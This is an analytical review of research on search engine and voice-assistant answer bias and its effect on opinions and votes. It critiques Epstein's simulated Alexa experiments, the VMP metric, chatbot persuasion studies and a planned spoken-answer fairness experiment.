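The researchers found no search engine manipulation effect. Of the people whose page was slanted against their view, 4% switched to the opposing view, compared with 6% of those who saw a balanced page. But only 13 undecided people, who should be the easiest to sway, saw a slanted page. Four adopted the page's majority view, four adopted the minority view, and five stayed undecided. Those numbers are too small to count against Epstein's results.

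People with opinions partly undid the slant by choosing what to read. When the page was slanted against their view, the only two results that agreed with them were at the bottom, yet these drew 28% of their clicks on average. Across all the pages, people with strong views gave 66% of their clicks to results that agreed with them, compared with 42% for people with weak views. The quarter of participants who did worst on a factual quiz about the topic gave 66% of their clicks to results that agreed with them, compared with 46% for the quarter who did best. Knowing more seems to have made people more willing to read the other side, though it is less clear that it affected how much their opinions changed.

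*Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (Wang and Liu, 2024) found the opposite pattern for strength of opinion, with people who started with stronger views moving further towards the middle. Each of the 1,321 participants made three searches on zoos, homework, school uniforms or social networking sites, and had to open at least three results per search. Wang and Liu excluded people who were neutral on all four topics. A possible explanation for the result is that people who "strongly agree" with a statement about homework hold that view less firmly than they would a view on abortion, which may rest on moral convictions. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people answer the same question again.

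Opinions weakened by 0.76 points after the first search and by only 0.05 more over the next two. They weakened after the first search whatever the results page looked like, which suggests that part of the change came from asking people the same question again. If reading the results caused the change, a single answer may have most of the effect of a long session.

Neither the number of biased pages nor their position in the session had an overall effect on attitudes. Position did matter for people who described themselves as less open to conflicting opinions. When one of the three pages favoured their existing view, that view weakened by 1.27 points if the page came first, 0.50 if second and 0.89 if third. These figures show no obvious pattern, and the groups had only 19 to 38 people each. Wang and Liu also looked for such effects after splitting participants by knowledge and by strength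 of opinion, which increases the risk of a chance finding. The results are therefore weak evidence that openness may limit the influence of search results.

### Without the choice of what to open

People reading search results strongly influence the share of each side they see. Even in the most slanted rankings that Draws and colleagues used, about a quarter to a third of the pages people opened came from the side ranked at the bottom. Someone listening to four spoken answers can't skip to the fourth. If three are PRO and one is CON, supporters and opponents of zoos both hear 75% PRO.

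A spoken answer removes the defence that Rieger and colleagues observed in people with strong opinions. With no list of results, they can't go to the bottom to find something they agree with, though they can still stop listening, dismiss what they hear or ask again in different words. Undecided people lose less, because few of them look for the other side on a screen anyway.

Speech also makes it easier to test whether order or share changes opinions. Researchers can set each side's share of the answers directly, so listeners' changing opinions can't affect which answers they hear. If share explains most of the search engine manipulation effect, evenly split lists should leave listeners with similar opinions whichever side comes first, and a three-to-one list should move them towards the majority. These predictions apply only to people who listen to the end, because someone who stops the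 assistant after the first answer hears only the side that came first.

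## A simulated Alexa and undecided voters

Robert Epstein's group followed its search engine experiments with tests of spoken answers. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) used that term for the influence of any system that replies to a question with one direct answer, such as a smart speaker, a chatbot or the box at the top of a search page. They found that one spoken answer could raise a candidate's support from about half of the listeners to about three-quarters. A later experiment produced the largest shifts the group had measured in 12 years. Many listeners changed their choice, but the group's reported percentages are easy to misread, and the listeners knew almost nothing else about the candidates.

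### One, four or six answers

The researchers recruited 1,138 American voters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The candidates were Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, who competed to be Australia's prime minister in 2019. Participants rated their familiarity with the two men at an average of 1.14 and 1.05, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 10. Everyone first read a biography of each man, about 120 words long, that covered his education, jobs and family but named no party or policy. Participants then rated both men, marked their preference on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5, and said which one they would vote for if they had to choose.

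Next, participants saw a list of ten questions on subjects such as terrorism, student debt and speed limits. The researchers left out divisive subjects such as abortion, because the same answer would have attracted some people and repelled others. When participants clicked on a question, a simulator called Dyslexa spoke the answer. They had to ask one, four or six questions, depending on their group. Then they rated the candidates and voted again.

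Each answer had two versions, identical except that the candidates' names were swapped. When asked who wanted closer relations with the United States, Dyslexa told some participants that Morrison did and that Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. It told others the reverse. Participants in the control groups heard answers that alternated between the two candidates.

In two of the groups, the researchers disguised the slant by "masking" it, making the second of the four answers favour the opposing candidate. The other three answers (75%) supported the favoured candidate.

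| Answers heard | Chose the favoured candidate, before and after | VMP | Shift on the 11-point scale | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73 → 105 of 142 | 43.8% | 1.09 | 4.9% |
| Four | 79 → 126 of 153 | 59.5% | 2.42 | 23.5% |
| Four, masked | 71 → 113 of 156 | 59.2% | 1.48 | 5.1% |
| Six | 76 → 126 of 145 | 65.8% | 2.46 | 40.7% |
| Six, masked | 84 → 126 of 154 | 50.0% | 2.06 | 7.1% |

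The head counts follow from the percentages and test statistics in the paper. In the first row, for example, the vote manipulation power (VMP) of 43.8% is an increase of 32 people from an initial 73.

In the control groups that heard four or six balanced answers, votes changed by about 7% at most. A single answer can't be balanced, so each person in the one-answer control group heard a slanted answer, chosen at random to favour Morrison or Shorten. The total vote in that group did not change at all. Presumably these people were as easy to sway as everyone else, but about half of them moved in each direction, as would happen with an assistant whose slant varied at random.

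### What the mask cost

With four answers, masking the slant barely changed VMP, which was 59.5% without the mask and 59.2% with it, while the proportion of people who reported bias fell from 23.5% to 5.1%. But the masked group happened to start with fewer supporters of the favoured candidate, which inflates VMP because it is a percentage increase. The masked group also ended with fewer supporters, 72% compared with 82% in the unmasked group. On the 11-point scale, the mask, a single contrary answer, reduced the shift by about 40% with four answers and by about 16% with six, where it made up a smaller part of the whole.

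This is some evidence that the share of answers favouring one candidate matters in speech. The masked and unmasked lists of four both began and ended with an answer for the favoured candidate, so the difference between them came from the 75% and 100% shares, not from which side came first or last. The experiment doesn't show whether order also matters, because no group heard the same mixture with the favoured candidate's answers at the other end.

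More people probably noticed bias than reported it. To avoid suggesting bias to participants, the researchers asked only whether anything had "bothered" them, then searched the replies for words such as "skewed". That method misses anyone who noticed a slant and didn't mind it. Someone who has heard only one answer about two strangers also has little to compare it with, so the 4.9% is not surprising.

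Epstein and colleagues conclude that noticing bias makes people trust an assistant less. In the unmasked group that heard four answers, support for the favoured candidate rose by 21.7% among people who reported bias and by 75.0% among the rest. But with six answers the figures were 63.3% and 67.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other groups, too few people reported bias to judge. In one of them, support rose by 300% among the eight people who reported bias, but that was a change from one person to four.

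### Three rounds of questions

The third experiment in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* was a follow-up that took place in March 2024 and used the same candidates. The researchers analysed data from 477 people, 159 in each of three groups: pro-Morrison, pro-Shorten and control. Participants chose two questions from a list of five, heard the answers in the voice of the original Alexa, and voted again. They did this three times, with new questions each time, so those in the slanted groups heard six answers favouring the same candidate.

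VMP rose from 72.1% after the first round to 91.2% after the second and 98.6% after the third. When the researchers asked participants at the end whether anything had bothered them, 19.8% of those in the slanted groups reported bias.

The paper describes the effects of repeated exposure as additive, but each round added less than the one before, partly because few people were left to win over. The percentages and test statistics match a starting count of 147 supporters among the 318 people in the slanted groups, rising to 253, 281 and 292. The gains were 106, 28 and 11, and nearly three-quarters of the total came from the first two answers. Someone who asks a smart speaker one or two questions about an unfamiliar candidate may get most of the effect of a longer session.

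The researchers did not preregister the experiment. This matters less than it would for a small or puzzling effect, because the result is large and consistent with the 2022 experiment.

### What the percentage means

With a VMP of 98.6%, 145 more people out of 318, or 46%, chose the favoured candidate. VMP divides this increase by the number of initial supporters, not by the number of participants, so a value near 100% does not mean that nearly everyone changed their mind.

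The highest possible VMP depends on how many people favoured the candidate at first. If the starting share of supporters is *s*, the ceiling is (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*. With the actual starting count of 147 out of 318, the ceiling was about 116%. If exactly half, or 159 people, had favoured the candidate at first, the ceiling would have been 100%, because support could at most double. A VMP of 72.1% would then mean that about 274 people favoured the candidate afterwards.

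Equally persuasive answers can therefore produce very different figures. In this invented example, a slanted answer always converts 60% of the people who preferred the opponent.

| Supporters at first, out of 100 | Supporters afterwards | VMP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68 | 240% |
| 50 | 80 | 60% |
| 80 | 92 | 15% |

Small differences in the starting share of supporters also distort comparisons between the two Alexa experiments. People who heard four answers in the earlier experiment moved further on the 11-point scale than people who heard two in 2024 (2.42 points compared with 2.08), and they ended with a higher level of support (82% compared with 80%). Their VMP was still lower, at 59.5% compared with 72.1%, because they started with more supporters.

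The forced choice also counts a slight change the same as a complete one. Someone who goes from −1 to +1 counts as a new vote, just like someone who goes from −5 to +5. After the third round in 2024, the average preference was strong but not extreme, at 3.09 on a scale that ended at 5.

In *Watching the watchers*, published by the group AlgorithmWatch in 2017, Zweig objects that VMP adds together the results of opposite manipulations. Her example is the first search engine experiment. In the group of 34 whose results favoured candidate A, the number choosing A rose from 8 to 22, so A won over 14 of the 26 people who had preferred B. In the group of 34 whose results favoured candidate B, the number choosing B rose from 23 to 24, so B won over one of the 11 who had preferred A. A real search engine would favour only one candidate, but VMP combines both results into a single figure of 48.4%,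 which describes neither.

Zweig would report each candidate's gain separately, as a share of all voters or of those who at first preferred someone else. In the Indian election experiment, where VMP was 10.6%, she calculates that the gains were 2% to 4% of all voters.

Part of this disagreement is about what VMP measures. Epstein and colleagues explain in a supplement that if a group of 100 starts evenly divided and 67 end up choosing the favoured candidate, VMP is 34%. That is also the winning margin, 67 to 33, although the candidate gained only 17 votes. VMP is therefore a reasonable estimate of the margin when the vote starts even. Epstein and Robertson's 2015 election formula described it as the proportion of voters who can be swayed, which is misleading. The research on issues has a similar problem. The 25.0% that Epstein and Li reported for opinions on artificial intelligence was a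 rise from 124 to 155 among 246 people, a gain of about one person in eight.

*The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* replies briefly to the criticism, noting that the article was not peer reviewed and arguing that the experiments may instead have underestimated the effect, because real users see slanted content many times. This doesn't address the arithmetic. But Epstein's group also reports shifts in the same direction on the 11-point scale and in people's ratings of the candidates, so the effect is not a product of the formula.

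The Alexa results are smaller under Zweig's preferred measures but still substantial. After a single spoken answer, the favoured candidate gained a net 32 people, equal to 46% of the 69 who had preferred his opponent and 23% of everyone in the slanted groups.

### Swapped facts

Exchanging the names meant that Morrison's supporters and Shorten's supporters heard the same policies in the same words, so neither group got better-written answers. But the exchange creates a problem for studying one-sided answers, because it changed the facts as well as the balance between them.

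According to the answer on homelessness, for example, only the favoured candidate had published a proposal for providing food and shelter. A listener who cares about homelessness and believes this has a good reason to prefer him. The answer on speed limits included the claim that a reckless driver had killed the favoured candidate's brother. People who changed their vote after such answers were responding sensibly to what they took to be information. The experiments therefore show mainly that people believe an assistant's claims about politicians they have never heard of.

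A one-sided answer can also be entirely true. If both candidates had plans to forgive student debt, an assistant could describe one plan and leave out the other. A few of Dyslexa's answers do this, describing the favoured candidate's policy without mentioning his opponent. But the published results combine all the questions, so they don't show whether leaving something out persuades people as effectively as a false contrast.

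Facts alone don't settle contested questions such as whether zoos should exist. Someone who hears that zoos breed endangered animals still has to decide whether animals should live in enclosures.

### Was it the voice?

Neither experiment included a group that read the answers instead of hearing them, so the experiments can't show what speech added. The nearest comparison in the 2022 paper is an experiment with boxes at the top of a search page. Among the 119 people who saw a slanted box above a balanced list of results, the VMP was 38.6% and the shift was 0.89 points on the 11-point scale. With a single spoken answer, the VMP was 43.8% and the shift was 1.09 points.

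Several other differences could explain this small advantage for speech. The boxes were about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and they contained an outright statement that one was the better candidate but few facts. Dyslexa's answers contained more information, which is probably why they changed people's ratings of the candidates' trustworthiness and likeability more than twice as much as the boxes did.

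The 2025 paper tested three simulators, which allows another comparison. On the simulator of X, formerly Twitter, participants read 14 posts per round, two of which were news alerts that disparaged one candidate. On the Google simulator, they searched for information about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in May 2016. The researchers had excluded anyone who had already decided how to vote, but the remaining participants rated their familiarity with both candidates at about 8 out of 10.

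| Simulator | Candidates | Chose the favoured candidate, before and after round one | VMP after rounds one, two and three | Shift on the 11-point scale after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Trump and Clinton | 48% → 55% | 14.3%, 20.2%, 22.6% | 0.40 |
| X | Morrison and Shorten | 51% → 77% | 49.7%, 61.8%, 69.1% | 1.83 |
| Alexa | Morrison and Shorten | 46% → 80% | 72.1%, 91.2%, 98.6% | 2.08 |

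The Alexa results look far larger than the Google results, but both the platform and the candidates differ. The X experiment helps to separate these two factors because its participants read on a screen about the same unfamiliar Australian candidates as in the Alexa experiment. On the 11-point scale, their shift was more than four times the shift for Trump and Clinton and only slightly smaller than the Alexa shift. The candidates' unfamiliarity therefore seems to explain more of the gap than the voice does.

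Even the remaining difference between X and Alexa may have nothing to do with sound. The alerts on X appeared among a dozen other posts, whereas Dyslexa answered questions that participants had picked themselves. Participants picked these questions by clicking on them on a screen. In spoken search, they would have had to think of a question, phrase it and say it aloud, which could affect the results. Isolating the effect of the voice would require giving some participants the same answers as text.

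### Asked again at once

In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung discussed the original search engine experiments. They had expected noise, and were impressed that all 60 comparisons between candidates' ratings went in the predicted direction. But they doubted the result had much to do with voting. Participants gave an opinion, received information, and were immediately asked for their opinion again, so they could reasonably assume the researchers wanted them to use what they had just learned.

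The objection applies more strongly to the simulated Alexa. A person who has heard one policy from one candidate, and nothing about the other candidate's policies, has only that policy to base a choice on. Changing a vote also has no consequences for participants, since the election is over and took place in another country. In 2024, participants also answered the same voting question four times in one session, with new information before each repetition. They may still have sincerely preferred Morrison at that moment, but only because they had heard nothing about the alternative.

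The 2025 paper acknowledges that its results don't show how long the changes last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives a rough idea. British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. The chatbot could respond to a person's doubts during the conversation, so the effect of two or three sentences from a smart speaker might fade faster.

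### Looking for replications

Epstein's group used the simulated Alexa again in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, in which 536 people saw or heard similarly slanted content on imitations of Google, Alexa and X, one after another in random order. VMP rose from 42.4% after one platform to 56.5% after two and 66.7% after three. This supports the finding that repetition adds to the effect. But the study comes from the same institute, and because the order varied, the combined figures don't isolate the effect of the spoken answers.

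No independent group appears to have repeated the voice experiments. The closest support comes from Bink and colleagues' tests of written featured snippets, where opinions shifted on average by well under one point on a 7-point scale.

In a newer field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) asked some participants to have one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Support for the chatbot's side rose by 21 percentage points compared with a control group. This is close to the 23-point increase from one spoken answer in the 2022 Alexa experiment, although the methods differ and the newer experiment concerned a real policy on which participants had already given an opinion. Epstein's results are therefore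 not unusually large for experiments that ask people for their views straight after a persuasive message. It is harder to tell whether such results apply to ordinary use.

### From 119 people to millions of votes

Epstein and colleagues estimate that slanted answers could shift more than 2.9 million votes in an American presidential election. The calculation has four steps:

1. About 150 million people vote.
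2. Ten per cent of them, or 15 million, are undecided and rely on computers for trustworthy answers.
3. Without slanted answers, these people would divide evenly, giving each candidate 7.5 million votes.
4. Slanted answers increase the favoured candidate's votes by 39%, which is about 2.9 million.

Since the opponent loses the same number, the margin becomes about 5.8 million votes, or nearly 4% of the total.

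The arithmetic is sound and does not treat VMP as the proportion of voters persuaded, but the assumptions are weaker. The 39% comes from the 119 people who saw slanted boxes about Gillard and Abbott, not from the voice experiment. The calculation applies it to American presidential candidates, whom even undecided voters have heard a great deal about. If the effect were 14.3%, as it was for one search about Trump and Clinton, the gain would be about 1.1 million votes. If only 40% of that effect lasted until the election, roughly the proportion that survived a month in the chatbot research, the gain would be about 430,000.

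The estimate also requires all 15 million undecided voters to ask about the candidates and hear a slanted answer. If one in ten did, the 430,000 votes would fall to 43,000. These substitutions are crude, because they mix results from search pages, conversations and guesswork, but they show how quickly the total falls when each assumption is slightly less favourable. Even 43,000 votes could decide a very close election if they fell in the right states.

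Every system also has to favour the same candidate. Epstein and colleagues consider this likely, citing news reports about political donations from technology companies and their employees. Those donations are evidence of the donors' preferences, not of what the assistants say. They also argue that the assistants' influence, unlike that of a billboard or a television commercial, is impossible to counteract. A rival campaign can't change the assistant's answer, but it can reach the listener in other ways, as the opposing programme did in Lumsdaine and Janis's radio experiment.

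Epstein and colleagues believe the true effect could be larger than their estimate, because as many as 60% of voters may be undecided six months before an election and people may hear slanted answers repeatedly for weeks. However, the effect of an answer heard that early would have to last through six months of campaigning. Velez and colleagues tested repetition directly and found a much weaker effect than the laboratory experiments would suggest.

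Researchers gave 3,160 American voters access to a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began arguing against the user's view on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, and continued for eight weeks. Support for the chatbot's side rose by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. A more sensitive measure combining three questions found a small effect, about a tenth the size of the effect from a single open conversation.

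One reason was that 40% of the participants never encountered an argument about basic income, even though the researchers had chosen a subject connected with jobs and money and added prompts to encourage conversations about the economy. Those who did also changed little. When the policy came up, the chatbot's remarks naming it were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

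Participants who used the slanted chatbot were slightly more likely to see it as biased and less willing to keep using it. This counts against the idea that a company could sway the public unnoticed. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect such a slant by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions, because the persuasion has to appear in its answers.

Their experiment tests hidden persuasion better than it tests one-sided answers to direct questions. The chatbot slipped its arguments into conversations about other things, whereas Dyslexa's listeners chose a question about the election and heard the answer. A voter who asks a smart speaker which candidate has a plan for homelessness is in a similar position to Dyslexa's listeners, and may be much easier to influence than someone who asks for help with a budget and gets a passing remark about basic income.

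## Four spoken answers: an experiment designed to separate order from share

Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues designed an experiment in which participants would listen to four short answers to a contested question. The researchers would control how many answers took each side and where in the list they came. This design avoids two problems with the simulated Alexa experiments, which never played people the same mixture of answers in different orders and whose slanted answers changed the facts as well as the balance.

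The experiment is still only a plan. Campbell (2024), in *ADM+S PhD Student wins third place at ACM ICMI’24*, reports that Pathiyan Cherumanal presented it at a conference in San Jose. No later paper or thesis appears to report results. The closest completed experiment with audio is by Wang and colleagues, who combined podcasts with search pages. The plan provides no evidence yet about whether spoken answers change opinions, but it shows what a proper test requires.

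### Turning web pages into spoken answers

The arguments come from the web pages that Draws and colleagues collected on their five topics, so the results can be compared with those of the on-screen experiment. The researchers use only pages that are relevant to the question, so that irrelevant answers can't put one side at a disadvantage.

The collection rates each page from −3 (strongly opposing) to +3 (strongly supporting). Some ratings have too few pages, so the researchers keep only pages rated −2, −1, +1 or +2, and call the positive ones PRO and the negative ones CON. Two mild PRO answers and two firmer CON answers therefore count as an even split.

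A web page is too long to read aloud, so ChatGPT shortens each one. It is first prompted to extract the page's reasons for supporting or attacking the proposition, depending on the page's label, and then to summarize those reasons in fewer than 30 words. Because the first prompt covers only one side, it tends to strip out concessions. The resulting answers have clear stances but are more one-sided than their sources. Someone would also need to check that each reason came from the page and not from ChatGPT itself.

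Amazon's text-to-speech program, Polly, then reads out every summary in the same kind of voice, so that tone can't favour either side. The quality of the arguments is harder to hold constant. The point about breeding endangered animals may be more persuasive than a point about jobs at the zoo. If the stronger argument comes first in one sequence and third in another, a difference in opinion could come from the argument rather than the order. Rotating the arguments through the positions would address this, but the researchers do not describe doing so. Ji and colleagues, whose team includes all four of these researchers, recommend controlling subtopics as well, since one argument about universal basic income may concern tax and another healthcare.

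### What each participant does

The researchers plan to recruit 400 people online in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each would go through six steps:

1. Answer some background questions and rate a proposition on a 7-point scale.
2. Read a short scenario that gives a reason to search, and ask a question aloud in their own words.
3. Listen to four answers, in one of four sequences that the researchers assign at random.
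4. Rate the proposition again.
5. Fill in questionnaires about open-mindedness and about how diverse the answers seemed.
6. Read a transcript of the answers and put them back in the order in which they heard them.

Asking aloud makes the task feel more like a real search, but the question has no effect on the answers. Someone who asks why zoos are cruel hears the same list as someone who asks what zoos are good for. This removes the slant that the wording of a question can introduce. Everyone also hears all four answers, unlike the people who chose what to open on a screen.

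Participants give the second rating before they see the transcript, so reading it can't affect the rating. The researchers suggest that participants in such studies may need a written summary afterwards so that they don't leave with a biased view. The transcript alone would not prevent this, because it contains the same three PRO answers and one CON answer.

The rules for assigning topics are less clear. A person who is neutral on a topic gets that topic, and a person who is neutral on none gets a random one. The researchers also want everyone to start with a mild view, but a random topic could be one the person feels strongly about.

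In step 5, the first questionnaire measures how willing people are to consider opposing views, and the second measures whether they notice that one side got less time. The researchers plan to use both scores as covariates, meaning they would adjust the comparison between groups for differences in these scores. Open-mindedness is reasonable to adjust for, because a minute of audio is unlikely to change it.

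Adjusting for perceived diversity is riskier because the answers affect that perception. A three-to-one list might persuade people partly because it sounds as if the other side has little to say. The adjustment would remove that part of the effect and make share look less important than it is. The researchers could avoid the problem by also reporting the results without this adjustment.

### Scoring a sequence for fairness

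Testing all 16 possible sequences of four answers would spread 400 people thinly, so the researchers chose four sequences. In two of them, the answers are split evenly between the two sides, and in the other two they are split three to one. Each pair includes one sequence with a good fairness score and one with a bad score.

The score combines three measures that Pathiyan Cherumanal, Spina and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval*, adapted from research on fair rankings. All three go down the list, look at the mixture of PRO and CON after each answer, and add up the departures from the mixture that would be fair, here an even split. Departures near the top count for more. The simplest measure is the normalised discounted difference, or rND. For four answers, before any rescaling, it is

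rND@4 = Σ |*p*ᵢ − 0.5| ÷ log₂(*i* + 1), for *i* = 1 to 4

where *p*ᵢ is the PRO share of the first *i* answers. Dividing by the logarithm gives the four positions weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43.

In PRO PRO CON CON, the PRO share is 100% after the first and second answers, 67% after the third and 50% after the fourth. These shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0.167 and 0 away from an even split, so the score is (1 × 0.5) + (0.63 × 0.5) + (0.50 × 0.167) + (0.43 × 0), or 0.90. In PRO CON PRO CON, the sides are level after two answers, so the second term becomes zero and the score falls to 0.58. A lower score means a fairer list, but no list can score zero because the first answer is always either PRO or CON.

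| Sequence | PRO share after 1, 2, 3 and 4 answers | rND@4 |
|---|---|---|
| PRO CON PRO CON | 100%, 50%, 67%, 50% | 0.58 |
| CON PRO PRO PRO | 0%, 50%, 67%, 75% | 0.69 |
| PRO PRO CON CON | 100%, 100%, 67%, 50% | 0.90 |
| PRO PRO PRO CON | 100%, 100%, 100%, 75% | 1.17 |
| PRO PRO PRO PRO | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 1.28 |

The second measure, rKL, replaces the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It gives extreme mixtures much more weight. A stretch with only PRO answers counts about 12 times as much as a two-to-one mixture in rKL, compared with three times in rND.

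The third, rRD, uses the ratio of PRO to CON answers, which leads to some odd scores. Two PRO answers and one CON make a ratio of 2, which is 1 away from an even ratio, but one PRO and two CON make a ratio of 0.5, which is only 0.5 away. The same imbalance therefore gets a worse score when it favours PRO. When there are no CON answers, the ratio is undefined and the formula treats it as zero. As a result, PRO PRO PRO PRO scores 2.56 and PRO PRO PRO CON scores a worse 2.99, although the second list includes an opposing answer.

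The measures also conflict in practice. In 2021 the researchers applied them to 21 sets of results from argument search systems entered in a competition. For about 56% of the possible pairs of systems, rND and rRD differed on which was fairer. Because the three measures agree so little, a combination of them is hard to interpret.

The more serious problem for this experiment is that the score mixes order with share. CON PRO PRO PRO counts as fairer than PRO PRO CON CON under rND, even though the first list has three PRO answers and only one CON. If the two "unfair" sequences together changed opinions more than the two "fair" ones, the result would not show whether order or share caused the difference.

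### What the four groups can show

Comparing the two evenly split lists with each other tests for an order effect. Comparing them with the three-to-one lists tests for a share effect, provided that the side with the larger share didn't also gain the first or last place.

Among evenly split lists, those that put both answers for one side first score worst. The experiment compares one such list with one that mixes the sides. Comparing PRO PRO CON CON with CON CON PRO PRO would be a stronger test, because any advantage of coming first or last would push the two groups of listeners in opposite directions. The gap between them would be roughly twice the effect in either group.

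The researchers intend to calculate attitude change as Draws and colleagues did, whose main test ignored its direction. Ignoring direction would be a mistake here, because the prediction for a three-to-one list is that people move towards the majority.

With 400 participants, about 100 would hear each sequence. A standard test comparing two groups of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small to medium effect. Only about 20 people would hear each sequence on a given topic, and a difference between two groups that small would have to be around 0.9 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. The experiment could therefore show that order or share matters across the five topics, but probably not whether either matters more for zoos than for bottled water.

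### Listeners who stop early

People at home don't have to listen to all four answers, and they may not want four. In *Presenting Web Search Results over a Speech-Only Channel with Minimal Cognitive Load*, a student project that compared three ways of speaking results, people preferred answers from a single source to answers that drew on several. Ji and colleagues also expect some users to lose patience with a long answer and ask for a shorter one.

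When people can stop listening early, the order of the answers affects the share they hear from each side. Suppose that 60% of listeners continue after each answer, a rate invented for illustration. Of 100 people, all hear the first answer, 60 the second, 36 the third and about 22 the fourth, for a total of about 218 answers heard. If the order is PRO PRO CON CON, 160 of those are PRO, or 74%.

| Sequence | PRO share of the list | PRO share of the answers people hear |
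|---|---|---|
| PRO PRO CON CON | 50% | 74% |
| PRO CON PRO CON | 50% | 63% |
| PRO CON CON PRO | 50% | 56% |
| CON CON PRO PRO | 50% | 26% |
| CON PRO PRO PRO | 75% | 54% |

The two grouped lists have the same share of PRO and CON answers, but their audiences hear very different mixtures. The list with three PRO answers comes out close to even because its only CON answer is the one everybody hears. The totals also don't show how many people hear only one side. With PRO PRO CON CON, 64 of the 100 people stop before they reach a CON answer, compared with 40 for PRO CON PRO CON.

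The share of PRO answers people hear depends heavily on how often they stop listening, which is unknown. If 90% continued after each answer, PRO answers would make up only 55% of what people heard from PRO PRO CON CON. People also wouldn't stop at random. A supporter of zoos might be satisfied after one PRO answer, while an opponent might keep listening for an answer they preferred. Supporters and opponents would then hear different shares from the same list, much as they see different shares from the same page of search results.

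Even if the experiment found no order effect among people who listened to the end, a company could not conclude that the order of its assistant's answers was harmless. To test that, researchers would have to let people interrupt the assistant, and record when they did.

The weights in the fairness score shrink like the audience in the example, but more slowly. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues point out that such weights come from models of web search, which do not account for how little people can hold in memory while listening.

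### What people remember from a spoken list

An answer's position could matter even to people who hear every answer, if they attend most to the first and last. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues report that users do this when a question is broad and has several subtopics. They cite *Results Presentation Methods for a Spoken Conversational Search System* (Trippas, Spina and colleagues, 2015), a paper on developing search that works entirely by speech.

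If both ends of a list have an advantage, the fairness score has the wrong weights for speech. PRO CON CON PRO and PRO CON PRO CON both get the best possible rND for four answers, but the first gives PRO both of the favoured places. The grouped list PRO PRO CON CON gets a worse score, even though it gives each side one favoured place.

Experience with screens may be a poor guide to spoken search. In *A Mixed-Method Analysis of Text and Audio Search Interfaces*, Vtyurina, Clarke and colleagues (2020) found, first online and then in a laboratory, that people select different results when they hear them than when they read them.

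In the last step of the planned experiment, participants put the transcripts back in order, which tests their memory directly. According to *Cognitive Functions of the Brain* (2019), people remember the order of recent items more easily, especially items they heard, and do worse as lists get longer. When they place an item too early, they tend to put the skipped item next. Most mistakes should therefore be swaps between neighbouring transcripts near the start of the list.

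Participants have the text in front of them, so this task measures their memory for order but provides little evidence of which arguments they remember. It is also a coarse test. Four answers have 24 possible orders, and a person who guesses puts one answer in the right place on average. Someone who swaps two PRO answers makes a mistake but still remembers correctly when each side was heard. Asking people to list the reasons they heard before showing them the transcript would reveal more about what they remember.

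A recall question could also detect confirmation bias. Ji and colleagues warn, however, that recall may not be sensitive enough for this, and that it also depends on working memory and on how well a person knows the language. The four-answer experiment at least records language proficiency.

### Brain and skin sensors instead of clicks

Memory tests and ratings come after the answers have finished. Ji and colleagues propose using sensors to follow what happens while people listen, and they made a first attempt in a pilot with seven people. Each participant wore a headset with 14 electrodes and a wristband that measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a sign of arousal. They went through 12 searches and rated how hard each spoken result was to understand.

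The easiest topic was Antarctic exploration, and the hardest was the registration of freighter ships. Brain activity was stronger on the hard topic. Skin conductance tended to rise over the minute on the hard topic and to fall or stay level on the easy one.

This suggests that sensors can pick up some difference between two spoken answers. But the study had seven participants and one topic of each kind, and the topics differed in other ways too, so it can't show that difficulty caused the difference. The brain data are also hard to interpret. The researchers cut the recordings into three-second segments and report peaks at moments within a segment, such as 0.75 seconds, but it isn't clear which words in a minute of continuous speech caused a given peak.

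The pilot did not vary stance, so it tests only a method of measurement, and even the results of a much larger version would be hard to interpret. Two experiments that Ji and colleagues review found higher skin conductance when people encountered a view they disagreed with, which fits the idea that disagreement is uncomfortable. A third, on team decisions, found higher skin conductance when people encountered information that supported their view. A rise during a PRO answer could therefore mean that the listener dislikes the answer or is starting to like it.

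Short answers make this harder because, as Ji and colleagues caution, a delayed response to one item can look like a response to the next. They have since used similar equipment with larger groups, collecting signals from 26 people in a laboratory (Ji, Hettiachchi and colleagues, 2024) and releasing recordings from 20 people who read some search results and listened to others (*SenseSeek Dataset*; Ji, Hettiachchi and colleagues, 2025). At the speed of the synthetic voice in the 2025 recordings, a 30-word answer lasts about 13 seconds. If the skin took several seconds to respond to a PRO answer, part of that response would occur during the CON answer that followed.

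The later data also show why sensors are attractive for speech. People took an average of 49 seconds to read a result (standard deviation 20 seconds) and 66 seconds to listen to one (standard deviation 4 seconds). Reading time varies with the reader, so it may reveal something about interest or difficulty, while listening time mostly reflects the length of the recording.

The sensor readings differed between listening and reading, mainly at the back of the head, but that area processes vision and the readers were looking at text. The researchers had also removed topics connected with politics, war, crises and conspiracy, because these might stir up feelings. That made the recordings easier to compare, but confirmation bias is most likely to appear on those topics. A test of bias would need people with known opinions to hear answers for and against their own side. The answers would have to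 be equally difficult and far enough apart for the body's response to one to fade before the next began.

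## Hearing an answer compared with reading it

Everyone in the planned four-answer experiment would listen rather than read, so even a clear result would not show whether speech itself made a difference. Testing that also requires a group that reads the same answers, which Epstein and colleagues did not include in their simulated Alexa experiments. Studies that compare listening with reading suggest that people find spoken information slightly more credible, mostly because they judge false information less harshly when they hear it. There is much less evidence that a slanted answer changes opinions more when people hear it than when they read it.

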